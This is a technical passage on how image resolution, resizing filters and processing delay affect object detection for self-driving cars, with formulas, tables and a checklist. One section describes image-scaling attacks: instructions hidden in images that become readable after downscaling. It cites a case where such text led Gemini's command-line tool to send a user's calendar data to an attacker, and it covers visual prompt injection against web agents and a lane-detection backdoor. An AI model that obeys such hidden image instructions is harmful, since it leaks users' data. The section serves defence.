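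Reading a traffic light's colour matters as much as detecting the light. At 90 m, a 0.3 m lens covers about 24 pixels in the example camera's full-size image, but only about 6 at half size. Most of those 6 are on the edge of the lens, where its colour mixes with the dark housing. A poor resizing method can distort the light further. In a driving simulator, Weng and Yun found that a scale factor of 0.75 significantly increased traffic-light violations but barely changed how often the car left its lane. They tested end-to-end models, so the result doesn't show whether the models missed the lights or misread their colour.

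Finally, the detector may find an object but draw its box imprecisely. Researchers measure the match by intersection over union, which is the area the detected and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a box 8 pixels wide is one pixel too far to the left, the score is 7/9, or 0.78. The same one-pixel error on a box 4 pixels wide gives 3/5, or 0.60.

Imprecise boxes don't explain most of the AP loss that Thavamani and colleagues measured. Such boxes can lower AP even when the detector finds every object, because the usual AP averages results over required overlaps from 0.50 to 0.95. But if they were the main cause, AP should have fallen more when the required overlap was stricter. Halving the image cut AP by 28% at a required overlap of 0.50 and by 25% at 0.75.

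### From box height to distance

A single camera can estimate the distance to an object of known height from the height of its box. With Z for the distance and h for the height of the box in pixels, the projection rule becomes

Z = fH / h.

Differentiating with respect to h and replacing h with fH/Z gives the distance error for each pixel of error in the box:

dZ = Z² / (fH).

For a 1.7 m pedestrian at 100 m and a focal length of 1,663 pixels, the error is 10,000 / 2,827, or about 3.5 m per pixel. Halving the image size halves the focal length in pixels, so the error doubles to about 7 m per pixel. The error grows with the square of the distance, so at 50 m it is 0.9 m per pixel at full size and 1.8 m at half size.

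These figures are based on an assumed box error of one pixel in both images. A detector that places edges to within a fraction of a pixel has smaller errors, and one whose pixel error shrinks in proportion to the image loses no accuracy from downscaling. The actual error has to be measured on the detector in use.

Small changes in box height affect the estimated speed even more than the estimated distance. If the box of the pedestrian at 100 m grows by one pixel between two frames 0.05 s apart, the estimated distance drops by about 3.5 m, as if the pedestrian were approaching at 70 m/s. Tracking software averages over many frames to remove such jumps, but this makes it respond later to real changes. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026), which used a roadside camera, notes that detectors and trackers can make distant stationary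 objects appear to jitter.

Assuming the wrong height causes a separate error that more pixels can't fix. A system that mistakes a 1 m child for a 1.7 m adult will place the child at 85 m instead of 50 m. Some methods avoid guessing by measuring something of standard size. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) uses the height of the characters on a license plate, but they are much smaller than a person, and the method works less well as the plate gets farther away. Radar, lidar or a second camera can measure distance without assuming a height.

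### Who is affected first

Children reach a detector's minimum size sooner than adults because they are shorter. In the example camera, a 1 m child at 90 m is 18 pixels tall in the full-size image and 9 in the half-size one, while an adult at that distance is 31 and 16. The child would have to be 53 m away to appear as tall as the adult at 90 m. Arbez and colleagues calculated that a 1 m child at 50 m would be 16.5 pixels tall on one of their thermal cameras and 23.3 on the other. These heights don't show how many children a detector would find.

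Cyclists are about as tall as pedestrians, but from behind they are much narrower than cars. In Kaundanya and colleagues' KITTI test set, 29% of the cyclists counted as small, compared with 21% of the pedestrians and 16% of the cars. Debris often covers even fewer pixels. *RoLID-11K* (2026), which tested detectors on roadside litter filmed from cars, found that fast YOLO models missed more litter than slower transformer models. Its developers blame the YOLO models' lower input resolution and lighter networks.

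Size doesn't explain every low score, though. Bicycle AP in Thavamani and colleagues' test stayed below 8 at all three input sizes and was slightly lower at full size than at 0.75 scale, so something other than resolution must have limited it. Hao and colleagues attribute part of the lower accuracy they found on riders to inconsistent labels, because one dataset's boxes include the bicycle or motorcycle while those in the other two include only the person. Dark clothing, unusual poses and too few training examples can also lower recall for a group.

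Running the same trained network on the same scenes with more pixels on each object is one way to isolate the effect of resolution. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) did this with a detector of flying drones. In one dataset, the network missed 73.5% of the smallest drones when the images were resized to 640 × 640, and 43.4% when it processed overlapping full-resolution pieces instead. Resizing therefore caused a large share of the misses, but many remained without it.

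An engineer can plot recall against height in pixels separately for adults, children and cyclists. If children have lower recall than adults of the same pixel height, a larger input image alone won't remove the difference. This comparison needs many small examples. Kaundanya and colleagues' test set has only 41 small cyclists, so one extra miss lowers their recall by 2.4 percentage points. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues split their data into five parts and tested on each in turn, their results varied most for tiny traffic lights.

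## Resizing without adding new errors

A poor resizing method loses more detail than necessary and can add patterns that weren't in the scene. Careful resizing avoids these errors, but it can't undo the small-object losses described above.

One row of a dark image might have a brightness of 0 at every pixel except one, which has 200 because it shows part of a distant pole in the headlights. At a scale factor of 0.25, each group of four pixels in the row becomes one. The simplest method copies one pixel from each group and discards the rest. If the bright pixel is the one copied, it keeps its full brightness, and otherwise it vanishes. Averaging gives 50 for the group containing the bright pixel, wherever in the group it falls, so the pole is fainter but always present.

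Copying can also create false patterns. Suppose the row alternates between 0 and 200, and the software copies every third pixel. The copied values also alternate, but each one now stands for three original pixels, so the stripes appear three times too wide. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) trace this error, called aliasing, to the sampling theorem, which requires at least two samples for each cycle of the finest pattern. Blurring the image before sampling it prevents aliasing by removing patterns too fine for the smaller image.

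A traffic-light lens 165 m from the 60° example camera covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels. If the software copies only every fourth pixel in both directions, it misses the patch entirely in 7 of 16 possible positions. The light would therefore be missing from about 44% of images as it drifted across the sampling grid, which would add to the flicker that delays braking.

### Filters and their cost

A resizing filter sets how much each nearby input pixel contributes to an output pixel. Nearest-neighbour copies the closest pixel. Bilinear reduces a pixel's weight linearly with distance. Bicubic uses a smooth curve that dips below zero, which keeps edges sharper but can leave faint halos beside them. Area averaging weights all the pixels in a block equally.

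Bilinear and bicubic filters prevent aliasing only if they widen as the image shrinks. Widening the filter has the same effect as blurring the image first. The table shows the brightest output pixel when each method resizes the bright line at a scale factor of 0.25, for the line's best and worst positions.

| Method | Pixels read per output pixel | Brightness, best / worst |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 200 / 0 |
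| Bilinear, fixed width | 4 | 100 / 0 |
| Bicubic, fixed width | 16 | 113 / 0 |
| Area averaging | 16 | 50 / 50 |
| Bilinear, widened | 64 | 44 / 31 |
| Bicubic, widened | 256 | 48 / 36 |

The fixed bicubic filter uses every pixel but can still lose the line, because it gives the outer pixels small negative weights. The widened filters spread some of the line's brightness into neighbouring output pixels.

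Good filtering needs little arithmetic compared with running the network. Libraries usually resize horizontally and then vertically, which takes fewer operations than the table suggests. Reducing a three-colour 1920 × 1200 image to 480 × 300 with the widened bicubic filter takes about 35 million multiplications, while the 32-channel first layer in the earlier example would need 124 million at the smaller size. Reading every camera pixel also takes memory bandwidth, and Quiring and colleagues warn that this may be too slow for some real-time systems. The camera sensor can average pixels itself instead. In simulations on three detection datasets, *HiRISE* (2024) found that this usually gave the same accuracy as resizing in the processor.

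In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) recommend the widened bicubic filter. When they shrank photographs and enlarged them again, widened filters reproduced the originals more accurately than fixed-width ones. But they studied image generators, so their results don't show which filter is best for detecting distant pedestrians. Area averaging is simpler and takes less computation, but its equal weights can blur detail that a detector needs.

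Averaging also reduces noise. If each pixel's noise is independent, averaging four pixels halves it and averaging 16 cuts it to a quarter. In *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler (2026) turned scattered pixels black or white in images of workshop tools before resizing them. YOLOv8 models averaged an AP of 78.3 with area averaging and 29.4 with bilinear resizing. The noise was extreme and the backgrounds were plain, so the gain would probably be smaller on a road at night.

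### Why the same filter name gives different pixels

Parmar and colleagues shrank a picture of a circle to an eighth of its size in several software libraries. Pillow widened its bilinear and bicubic filters to match the reduction. With their default settings, OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow kept the filters at a fixed width and produced jagged, broken circles. TensorFlow 2 had an anti-aliasing option, but it was off by default. These results are for library versions from around 2021, so engineers should check the version they use.

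The fault can go unnoticed at mild scale factors. At exactly 0.5, a fixed bilinear filter centred between two pixels weights them equally, just as area averaging does. The filter starts skipping pixels only when the image shrinks further.

Libraries also differ in where they place the samples. One convention centres output pixel p on input position pβ, where β is 1 divided by the scale factor, and another centres it on (p + 0.5)β − 0.5. The two positions are (β − 1)/2 original pixels apart, which is 0.5 pixels at half size and 1.5 at quarter size. Under the pβ convention, a fixed bilinear filter at half size copies a single input pixel for each output pixel. The bicubic curve also comes in several versions.

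The detector's boxes can shift if the network was trained with one convention for sample placement and the car uses the other. In *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, Borji (2022) moved a detector's boxes by one pixel, and average precision fell by 8.4% overall and by 23.1% for small objects.

### When training and the car resize differently

Engineers often resize training images with a Python library but use faster code or dedicated hardware in the car. *SysNoise* (2023) measured how much such a switch can reduce accuracy by training Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs resized with Pillow's bilinear filter, then testing it with other filters and libraries. Average precision (AP) was 37.4 with the original method, and switching lowered it by 1.1 points on average and 3.2 at worst. Combining the resizing change with other differences between training and deployment,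 such as how layers round their output sizes, lowered AP by 10.7 points.

The resizing loss could be larger in a car. Most of the photographs were smaller than the network's input, so the test mainly enlarged them and revealed little about the aliasing that shrinking causes. In street scenes, however, changing the resizing method moved the scores of networks that label every pixel by only 0.06 points at most. Roads and buildings fill most of those pixels, so errors on small objects can have little effect on the score.

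Training a network with several resizing methods makes it less sensitive to which one is used later. An image classifier trained only with Pillow's bilinear filter was 76.6% accurate with that filter, 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear filter and 72.1% with nearest-neighbour. When the researchers instead chose a resizing method at random during training, accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.4% with all six methods they tested. Several general techniques for making networks more robust did not help with resizing.

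An engineer can find a mismatch between the training code and the car's code before running any detections, by processing the same saved raw camera frames with both and subtracting the resulting tensors, the arrays of numbers that enter the network. Rounding should change an 8-bit brightness value by no more than about one level. Larger differences along edges suggest a different filter or sample position, while larger differences across whole surfaces suggest a different colour conversion or brightness scale.

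Artificial test images make the cause of a resizing error easier to identify. Resizing an image with a single bright pixel shows the filter's weights directly. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits describes using checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges to work out which resizing code a system runs.

If the tensors differ, the next step is to run the detector on both and compare recall for each object size. *ML-EXray* (2021) describes a tool that automates a similar process for small devices. It runs the same data through the device and a reference system, compares their accuracy, then compares the networks layer by layer to find where the results diverge.

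### Why a one-pixel shift can change the output

Aliasing can also occur inside the network, because many layers shrink their feature maps without blurring them first. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each group. Pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the pattern moves by one pixel, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, and the alternation is lost.

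Zhang added a blur between finding the largest values and discarding the rest. The two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are closer together. With the blur, ResNet-50, a common image classifier, assigned shifted copies of an image to the same class up to 2.1 percentage points more often, and its accuracy rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

Detectors have the same weakness. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) shifted images by at most one pixel and selected the best and worst shift for each. AP at a required overlap of 0.50 differed between these extremes by 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. Blurring inside the network reduced the gap by about 30% for the two detectors they retrained. A random shift would change AP much less than this, but the gaps show that some detections depend on where an object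 falls on the pixel grid.

Blurring only partly solves the problem because a network's nonlinear operations, such as setting negative values to zero, can create new fine patterns after the blur. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that, for images unlike the training photographs, networks with blurring still changed their predicted class up to 20% of the time after a one-pixel shift.

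*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a later network design whose output stays the same when pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. When a real camera turns, new scenery enters the image instead. Shifman and Weiss tested this more realistic shift in *Lost in Translation* (2024) and found that a one-pixel move could still fool a network designed for wrap-around shifts 11% of the time.

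Shifman and Weiss found that even OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two large models trained on huge image collections, are sensitive to small shifts. For about 40% of images, a one-pixel shift could change which other image the model treated as most similar. Predicted classes were steadier, but such a shift could still change DINOv2's class for about 7% of images. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a transformer that is about 99% consistent under wrap-around shifts, including shifts of a fraction of a pixel, and handles realistic shifts better than similar models. Its anti-aliasing adds computation, which a car may not be able to spare.

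### Images designed to change when they shrink

An attacker can alter an image so that, after resizing, the network receives a different picture from the one a person sees in the original. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) introduced these image-scaling attacks and demonstrated them against commercial image-recognition services. They work because a fixed-width filter may use only a small share of the original pixels. By changing mainly those pixels, an attacker can control the small image while leaving the large one looking almost normal. Quiring and colleagues show that, for a filter σ pixels wide and an image whose sides shrink by a factor of β, this share is at most (σ/β)². At a scale factor of 0.25 (β = 4), that limit is 6% for nearest-neighbour and 25% for bilinear.

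The attacker needs exact control of the image file and must know, or work out, the resizing method and the network's input size, but doesn't need to know anything else about the network. The image must also shrink a lot. Quiring and colleagues showed altered images to 36 people, who missed most of the changes when OpenCV or TensorFlow reduced the width and height to less than a fifth of the original. They always noticed the changes needed to fool Pillow's widened bilinear and bicubic filters.

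Area averaging is a strong defence because the attacker has to change many more pixels. However, traces of the hidden image can remain and may still cause a wrong classification. Quiring and colleagues also propose replacing each pixel the resizer will use with the median of its neighbours. This removes the traces but takes longer as the scale factor gets smaller. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes methods for finding altered images, which could help a company screen a training set.

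TU Braunschweig (2020), where Quiring's group worked, said that no real attacks had been reported. Five years later, Trail of Bits used such an attack against Google's Gemini command-line tool and other AI assistants. Text that became readable only after resizing made the Gemini tool send a user's calendar data to an attacker. Trail of Bits advises against relying on the choice of filter for protection. It recommends avoiding downscaling, showing users the image the model receives, and requiring confirmation before sensitive actions.

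Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, made images with hidden instructions that became readable only after heavy shrinking. The attack worked 59% of the time on average against four commercial models, although web-browsing agents carried out the instructions in only about 4% of cases. General image transformations gave little protection, but checking whether an image's content stayed consistent across resolutions cut the success rate from 61% to 24%.

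### Altered files and objects on the road

These attacks alter a digital file, which is much easier than controlling the pixels that a moving camera records. In the 60° example camera, a sign 1 m wide covers about 33 pixels at 50 m. If the car approaches at 30 m/s and the camera takes 20 images a second, the sign is about one pixel wider in the next image. A printed pattern aligned with every fourth pixel in one image would therefore be out of line across part of the sign in the next. Lens blur, colour processing and vibration would disturb it further. An attacker with access to the car's stored or transmitted images would not face these obstacles.

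The evidence for driving concerns training data. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes using image scaling to hide altered training images, so that their lane labels look correct to a person checking them at full size. The network learns to respond wrongly to a certain object, which an attacker can later place on the road. The car's resizer doesn't have to be vulnerable by then, because the network has already learned the response. Of 21 open-source lane-detection models the researchers examined, nine used OpenCV's bilinear or bicubic filter, which had a fixed width in the version Quiring and colleagues studied. Carmakers should therefore inspect training images from outside sources at the size the network receives.

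### Checklist for the resizing step

- Use area averaging or a filter that widens as the image shrinks. If the software also warps the image, adjust the width to the amount of shrinking in each area.
- Set anti-aliasing explicitly, and record the library version, filter, sample positions and colour conversion.
- Use the same resizing code in training and in the car. If that isn't possible, train with several methods, including the car's.
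- Compare stored tensors after every change to the camera software, library or chip.
- Convert boxes back to camera coordinates with the same sample positions that the resizer used.
- Shift test images by one pixel and count the small objects that appear or disappear.
- Check training images from outside sources at both full size and network size.

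## Choosing one input size: detail against delay

A larger input image helps a detector find distant objects but takes longer to process, so the objects have moved by the time the detector outputs their bounding boxes. Ordinary average precision (AP) doesn't measure the effect of this delay because it compares each result with the image the detector processed. A fair comparison of input sizes has to account for both lost detail and delay.

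### Streaming accuracy

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed a score called streaming accuracy, which compares the latest available output with the scene as it is now. Frame i arrives at time t_i and has true boxes y_i. The detector finishes its j-th output, ŷ_j, at time s_j. For each frame, the test finds the latest output that was already complete:

φ(t_i) = the largest j for which s_j < t_i.

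It then scores all the pairs (y_i, ŷ_φ(t_i)) with an ordinary measure. If that measure is AP, the result is streaming AP.

If a camera takes 30 images a second, frames 0, 1, 2 and 3 arrive at 0, 33, 67 and 100 ms. A detector that needs 60 ms per image starts on frame 0 and finishes at 60 ms. Frame 1 arrives before there is any output, so all its objects count as missed. When frames 2 and 3 arrive, the latest output is still from frame 0, which is 67 and 100 ms old, respectively.

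Suppose a person is jogging across the road about 42 m from the 60° example camera. The person's box is 20 pixels wide and moves 3 pixels per frame. At frame 2, the detector's box from frame 0 is 6 pixels out of place, and its overlap with the true box is 14/26, or 0.54. At frame 3, it is 9 pixels out of place and the overlap is 11/29, or 0.38. AP usually requires an overlap of at least 0.50, so frame 3 counts as one missed person and one false alarm, even though the box was exact for the image the detector processed.

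Waiting can make the output fresher. At 60 ms, the computer could start on frame 1, which is already 27 ms old, or wait 7 ms for frame 2. Either result would be ready when frame 4 arrives at 133 ms, but the one from frame 2 would be 33 ms more recent. Li and colleagues wrote a scheduler that waits in such cases, which raised streaming AP by 1.0 point.

### The best size in 2020

Li and colleagues tested detectors on the Argoverse-HD driving videos, which run at 30 frames a second, using one GTX 1080 Ti desktop GPU. They had not trained any of the detectors on driving images. They timed each detector from when an image was in main memory until the boxes were in main memory too, so the timing excluded the camera and the car's response.

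| Method | Scale factor | Mean time per image | Streaming AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector (HTC) | 1.0 | 701 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector (RetinaNet) | 0.2 | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Best detector alone (Mask R-CNN) | 0.5 | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Mask R-CNN with scheduling | 0.5 | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| Mask R-CNN with scheduling and forecasting | 0.5 | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| The same, with the size chosen again | 0.75 | 93 ms | 17.8 |

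The accurate detector had an average precision (AP) of 38.0 when the researchers ignored its delay. In the streaming test, the camera took about 21 more images while the detector processed one. The fast detector kept up with the camera, but its 384 × 240 input lost so much detail that its small-object AP was 0.0. The input size with the best overall score was a compromise. At that size, the detector took almost two frame intervals per image and still found hardly any small objects, with a small-object AP of 1.0.

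Li and colleagues found that a larger image became worthwhile when they forecast each object's movement. They linked each object's bounding boxes across successive detection results, then used a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, to move each box to the object's likely current position. This took less than 2 ms.

Without forecasting, the position error is the full distance the object moves during the delay. A car crossing at 10 m/s moves 1 m in 0.1 s. If the filter knows the car's speed and the car starts braking at 6 m/s², the forecast is wrong by only ½ × 6 × 0.1², or 0.03 m. Real errors are larger because the filter has to estimate speed from imprecise boxes. But forecasting can't help with an object the detector never found. It therefore reduced errors from delay more than errors from lost detail, and the best scale factor rose from 0.5 to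 0.75.

A simulated computer with unlimited GPUs reached a score of only 20.3. More GPUs let the computer start on each new frame while it is still processing earlier ones, but each frame takes just as long. Each frame takes 93 ms to process and a new one arrives every 33 ms, so only three or four are in progress at once, and four GPUs were enough to reach the maximum score. Delay accounts for only part of the gap between 20.3 and 38.0, because Mask R-CNN was less accurate than HTC even with delay ignored, with an AP of 30.6.

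The best input size also depended on the chip. A V100 cut Mask R-CNN's processing time at full size from 140 ms to 99 ms, which made full size the best choice when forecasting was used.

### Detectors that keep up with the camera

Newer detectors can process an image in less than the 33 ms between frames. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* that if a result is ready before the next frame arrives, the test compares it with that frame, whether the detector took 10 ms or 30 ms. Enlarging the image therefore adds no penalty for delay until the running time passes 33 ms.

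The remaining lag of one frame still lowers the score. With half-size images, the YOLOX-L detector took 18 ms on a V100. Its AP was 38.3 with delay ignored and 31.2 in the streaming test. When the researchers skipped frames to simulate driving twice as fast, the streaming score fell to 24.9. They built StreamYOLO, which combines information from the current and previous frames, and trained it to output the boxes for the next one. It scored 36.1 at normal speed and 33.3 at double speed. Adding a Kalman filter to YOLOX-L worked almost as well, with scores of 35.5 and 31.8.

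*StreamYOLO* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the work, raised the half-size score to 36.9. *DAMO-StreamNet* (2023) reports results at both half and full size. *Transtreaming* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024; presented at a 2025 conference) describes a detector that makes predictions for several future moments at once and outputs the prediction closest to the present.

| Detector | Input | Extra driving data | Streaming AP |
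|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, extended version | 960 × 600 | No | 36.9 |
| *DAMO-StreamNet* | 960 × 600 | No | 37.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 960 × 600 | No | 38.2 |
| *DAMO-StreamNet* | 1920 × 1200 | No | 43.3 |
| Yang and colleagues, extended version | 960 × 600 | Yes | 41.1 |
| Yang and colleagues, first version | 1920 × 1200 | Yes | 42.3 |

Full-size images gave better results in both pairs. With extra data, they raised Yang and colleagues' overall score by only 1.2 points but raised small-object AP by 5.9 points, from 18.0 to 23.9. The benefit may be larger than this, because the half-size detector also had an improved training method.

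Full-size images had already done well in a 2021 streaming contest. Gu, Wang and Qin (2021), in *Real-time Streaming Perception System for Autonomous Driving*, took second place with a full-size YOLOv5 model on a V100. On the validation videos, its AP was 47.6 with delay ignored and 36.1 in the streaming test. The winning entry used images that were 1,440 pixels on the shorter side, according to Yang and colleagues, while the camera's were 1,200. Enlarging an image spreads small objects over more of the network's grid cells, although it adds no detail.

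All these tests used a single camera and desktop or data-centre GPUs. In *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that combines images from six cameras and places boxes in three dimensions. Its scores below are not comparable with the 2D scores above.

| Computer | Sets of six images per second | Streaming AP in 3D |
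|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 desktop GPU | 24.3 | 40.3 |
| GTX 1060, an older desktop GPU | 5.9 | 39.8 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 1.8 | 35.3 |

Forecasting made up for most of the delay until the computer became very slow. The Orin is the closest of the three to a car's computer, and on it the detector scored 5.4 points more than StreamPETR, an earlier detector without the new forecasting method. But Peng and colleagues note that an output can be as old as twice the processing time. At 1.8 sets a second, that is about 1.1 s. In that time a car at 30 m/s travels 33 m, and the forecast cannot include a child who steps into view.

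### Comparing detail and delay in metres

For a car that has to brake, detail and delay can be compared by converting both into metres. On a GTX 1080 Ti, the detector that Thavamani and colleagues tested took 84 ms longer at full size than at half size, from preparing the image to producing the final boxes. A car at 30 m/s travels 2.5 m in that time. Li and colleagues found a difference of 83 ms for Mask R-CNN on the same type of GPU.

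With the 60° camera and the 20-pixel rule, full-size images let the car detect a pedestrian 70 m farther away, but the car travels 2.5 m during the added delay. That delay would have to be 2.3 s to cancel out the gain.

Using half-size images also lowers the safe speed much more than the extra delay does. On a dry road, a car using full-size images without the extra 84 ms can stop within its detection range at speeds up to about 138 km/h. The delay lowers that limit to about 136 km/h, while half-size images lower it to 95 km/h.

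Yet Li and colleagues' streaming test on the same type of GPU favoured scale factors of 0.5 and 0.75. The results differ because streaming AP depends on the position of every box, including those of nearby objects that move quickly across the image. A stationary pedestrian straight ahead hardly moves in the image. At 100 m, the pedestrian is 28.3 pixels tall and grows by only 0.7 pixels in the 84 ms after the image is taken, with the car travelling at 30 m/s, so the old box is still accurate enough for braking. For this hazard, detecting the pedestrian early matters much more than having a slightly more recent box.

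### When delay outweighs detail

The 2.5 m loss applies to one camera and one detection. A system that requires three detections in a row waits longer. In the worst case, the pedestrian comes into range just after the camera takes an image, so four processing periods pass before the third detection is ready. If the computer also processes images from eight cameras one after another and releases the results together, each period is eight times as long.

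| Scale factor | Time per image | Pedestrian range | Distance left, one camera | Distance left, eight cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 ms | 71 m | 65 m | 22 m |
| 0.75 | 87 ms | 106 m | 96 m | 22 m |
| 1.0 | 135 ms | 141 m | 125 m | 12 m |

The table uses Thavamani and colleagues' timings and a speed of 30 m/s, at which the car needs 75 m to brake. With one camera, the two larger sizes leave enough distance, but half size doesn't. With eight cameras processed in sequence, no size leaves enough, and full size leaves the least. Since shrinking every image can't fix this, the eight-camera system needs a faster computer or a schedule that processes the front camera more often than the others.

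Detail also matters less when a hazard appears close to the car. Suppose a 1 m child runs out from behind a parked van, 13.5 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. The child is already about 62 pixels tall in the half-size image. With a total delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car stops after 13.3 m. With an extra 84 ms of delay, it would need 14.2 m to stop and would hit the child at about 10 km/h.

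Delay lowers detection accuracy much more for objects that move quickly relative to their size in the image. In *Bend the Clock*, Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026) studied event cameras, which report brightness changes at individual pixels instead of taking whole images. They divided road users into three equal groups by how far each moved relative to the size of its bounding box. A delay of 33 ms lowered AP by 0.5 points in the slowest group, 2.2 in the middle one and 10.1 in the fastest.

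Software can correct for the car's own movement much more easily than for the movement of other objects. In a test reported in *AsyncBEV* (2026), data from the camera and the lidar, a laser scanner, were half a second apart. Even after software corrected for the car's movement, AP for stationary objects fell slightly, from 61.0 to 58.6, and AP for moving objects fell from 36.8 to 11.9. The delay in this test came from mismatched sensor timing, but computing delay causes the same kind of error because it also leaves the system with old positions.

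Delay lowers detection scores for small objects, as does shrinking the image. In the extended StreamYOLO tests, delay reduced scores most for people, traffic lights and stop signs. It had less effect on buses and trucks, because their larger boxes keep more of their overlap with the objects' current positions.

Because a slow detector drops frames, a small increase in running time can cause a much larger increase in delay. At 30 images a second, a detector that takes 31 ms always has a result from the previous frame ready. If it takes 35 ms, the latest result usually comes from two frames back, so an extra 4 ms doubles the result's age from 33 ms to 67 ms. Zhang and colleagues found that one detector's running time varied from 15 to 31 ms on the same GPU as the workload changed. A slightly larger image could push only that detector's slowest frames past 33 ms, and a comparison of average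 times would not show this.

Delay can also make steering unstable. In a very simple model, the car is a distance y to the side of its intended path and steers back in proportion to the last distance it measured:

y′(t) = −k y(t − L).

k sets how strongly the car corrects, and L is the total delay. The car settles onto its path only if kL is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With k = 2 per second and a delay of 0.5 s, kL is 1.0. An extra 84 ms raises it to 1.17, and the car still settles. With eight times that extra delay, 672 ms, kL is 2.3 and the car swings wider around the path each time. Real controllers also predict the car's motion and can tolerate more delay, so an engineer needs a closed-loop test, in which the outputs steer the car, to find the actual limit.

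### A procedure for choosing the size

1. **Remove avoidable delay.** Li and colleagues saved 21 ms per half-size image, more than a quarter of the total, by moving image preparation from the main processor to the GPU. Savings like this may make room for a larger input.

2. **List the sizes that could work.** Use the range formula to rule out any size that leaves too few pixels on a hazard at the required distance. Include full size, even if it seems too slow.

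3. **Time each size on the car's own chip under full load.** Run all the cameras and the other driving software at the same time, with the chip at its normal operating temperature. Measure from image capture to usable output. Include crowded scenes, because detectors that examine proposed regions often take longer when there are many objects. Li and colleagues note that slow frames tend to follow one another, so the delay may last longest in the busiest traffic.

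4. **Use the slowest runs, not the mean.** One event-camera detector in Sen and colleagues' tests took 29.9 ms on average, which fits within a 33.3 ms frame interval, but a tenth of its runs took longer than 37.3 ms. Even a limit that only one frame in a thousand exceeds fails about every 33 s at 30 images a second. Measured times also can't prove the worst-case execution time, the longest the computation could ever take. If a late result would be dangerous, the system needs a proven limit or a safe response to a missed deadline.

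5. **Retrain the detector at each size.** Then reset its confidence threshold and add the same forecasting method to each version. Without these steps, the comparison may favour the size the detector was originally trained on.

6. **Compare the results by distance.** Replay recorded drives with the measured delays and note how far away each hazard is when the system confirms it. Subtract the distance the car travels before the brakes take hold, then compare what remains with the braking distance. Report adults, children, cyclists, traffic lights and debris separately, and test hazards that appear suddenly at close range as their own group.

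7. **Check which errors change the car's actions.** Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, judge a low-resolution result by whether it leads to the same braking decision as a high-resolution one. An engineer can count the frames in which each smaller size changes that decision. The high-resolution detector can also be wrong, so labelled hazards are still necessary.

If several input sizes pass, the safest is the one with the largest margin for its worst hazard, even if another has a higher average score.

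## Full-resolution crops and cascades

A network that processes the whole frame at one size uses as many pixels for a patch of sky as for an equal patch of distant road. A car can instead process the whole frame at reduced size and separately process a few small areas, called crops, cut from the full-resolution image. Objects in a crop keep every pixel the camera recorded, and the computing time depends on the crop's area. The main difficulty is choosing where to crop before the detector has found the hazards.

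### Traffic lights and other known places

Traffic lights are the easiest case because most of them stay in one place. A car needs a camera to detect the colour of a standard light because radar and lidar cannot. Fairfield and Urmson (2011), in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, described how to map the three-dimensional positions of lights automatically and use the map to predict where each one will appear in the camera image. The map also recorded what each light controls, so that a car turning left would not obey the signal for traffic going straight on.

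Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* documents the steps in version 2.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform:

1. **Find the light in the map.** The software uses the car's estimated position to look up the lights ahead. The map stores four corner points for each one.
2. **Project it into the image.** Calibration data, which describe the lens and how the camera sits on the car, convert the four points into pixel positions.
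3. **Add a margin and cut the crop.** The predicted box can be well off the real light, so the software searches a larger area around it.
4. **Refine the box.** A detection network finds the exact outline of each light in the crop. The software then picks the lights that best match the predicted positions and shapes.
5. **Read the colour.** Another network gives each box a probability of being red, yellow, green or black. If no probability is high enough, the output is "black", which here means uncertain.
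6. **Check recent frames.** If the colour is uncertain, the software can reuse a recent certain one. It changes any yellow that follows red back to red, because in the sequence it assumes, yellow comes only after green.

Autoware has used a similar design. TIER IV's *Detection*, from the company that started Autoware, explains that cropping camera images directly from map data sometimes fails because of calibration errors. Its sample design therefore uses the map only to choose a rough region, and a fine detector finds the traffic light within it.

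The size of the margin depends on how wrong the car's estimated pose (its position and direction) can be. If the position is off by up to e metres across the line of sight and the direction by up to an angle δ, a light at distance D can appear up to

m = f(e/D + tan δ)

pixels from its predicted place. For the 60° example camera, with errors of 0.5 m and 1°, m is 37 pixels at 100 m and 71 pixels at 20 m. A housing 1 m tall and 0.35 m wide then needs a crop of about 80 × 91 pixels at 100 m and 170 × 224 at 20 m. These crops have 0.3% and 1.7% of the pixels in a 1920 × 1200 frame, so even a generous margin is cheap.

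### Telephoto and wide cameras

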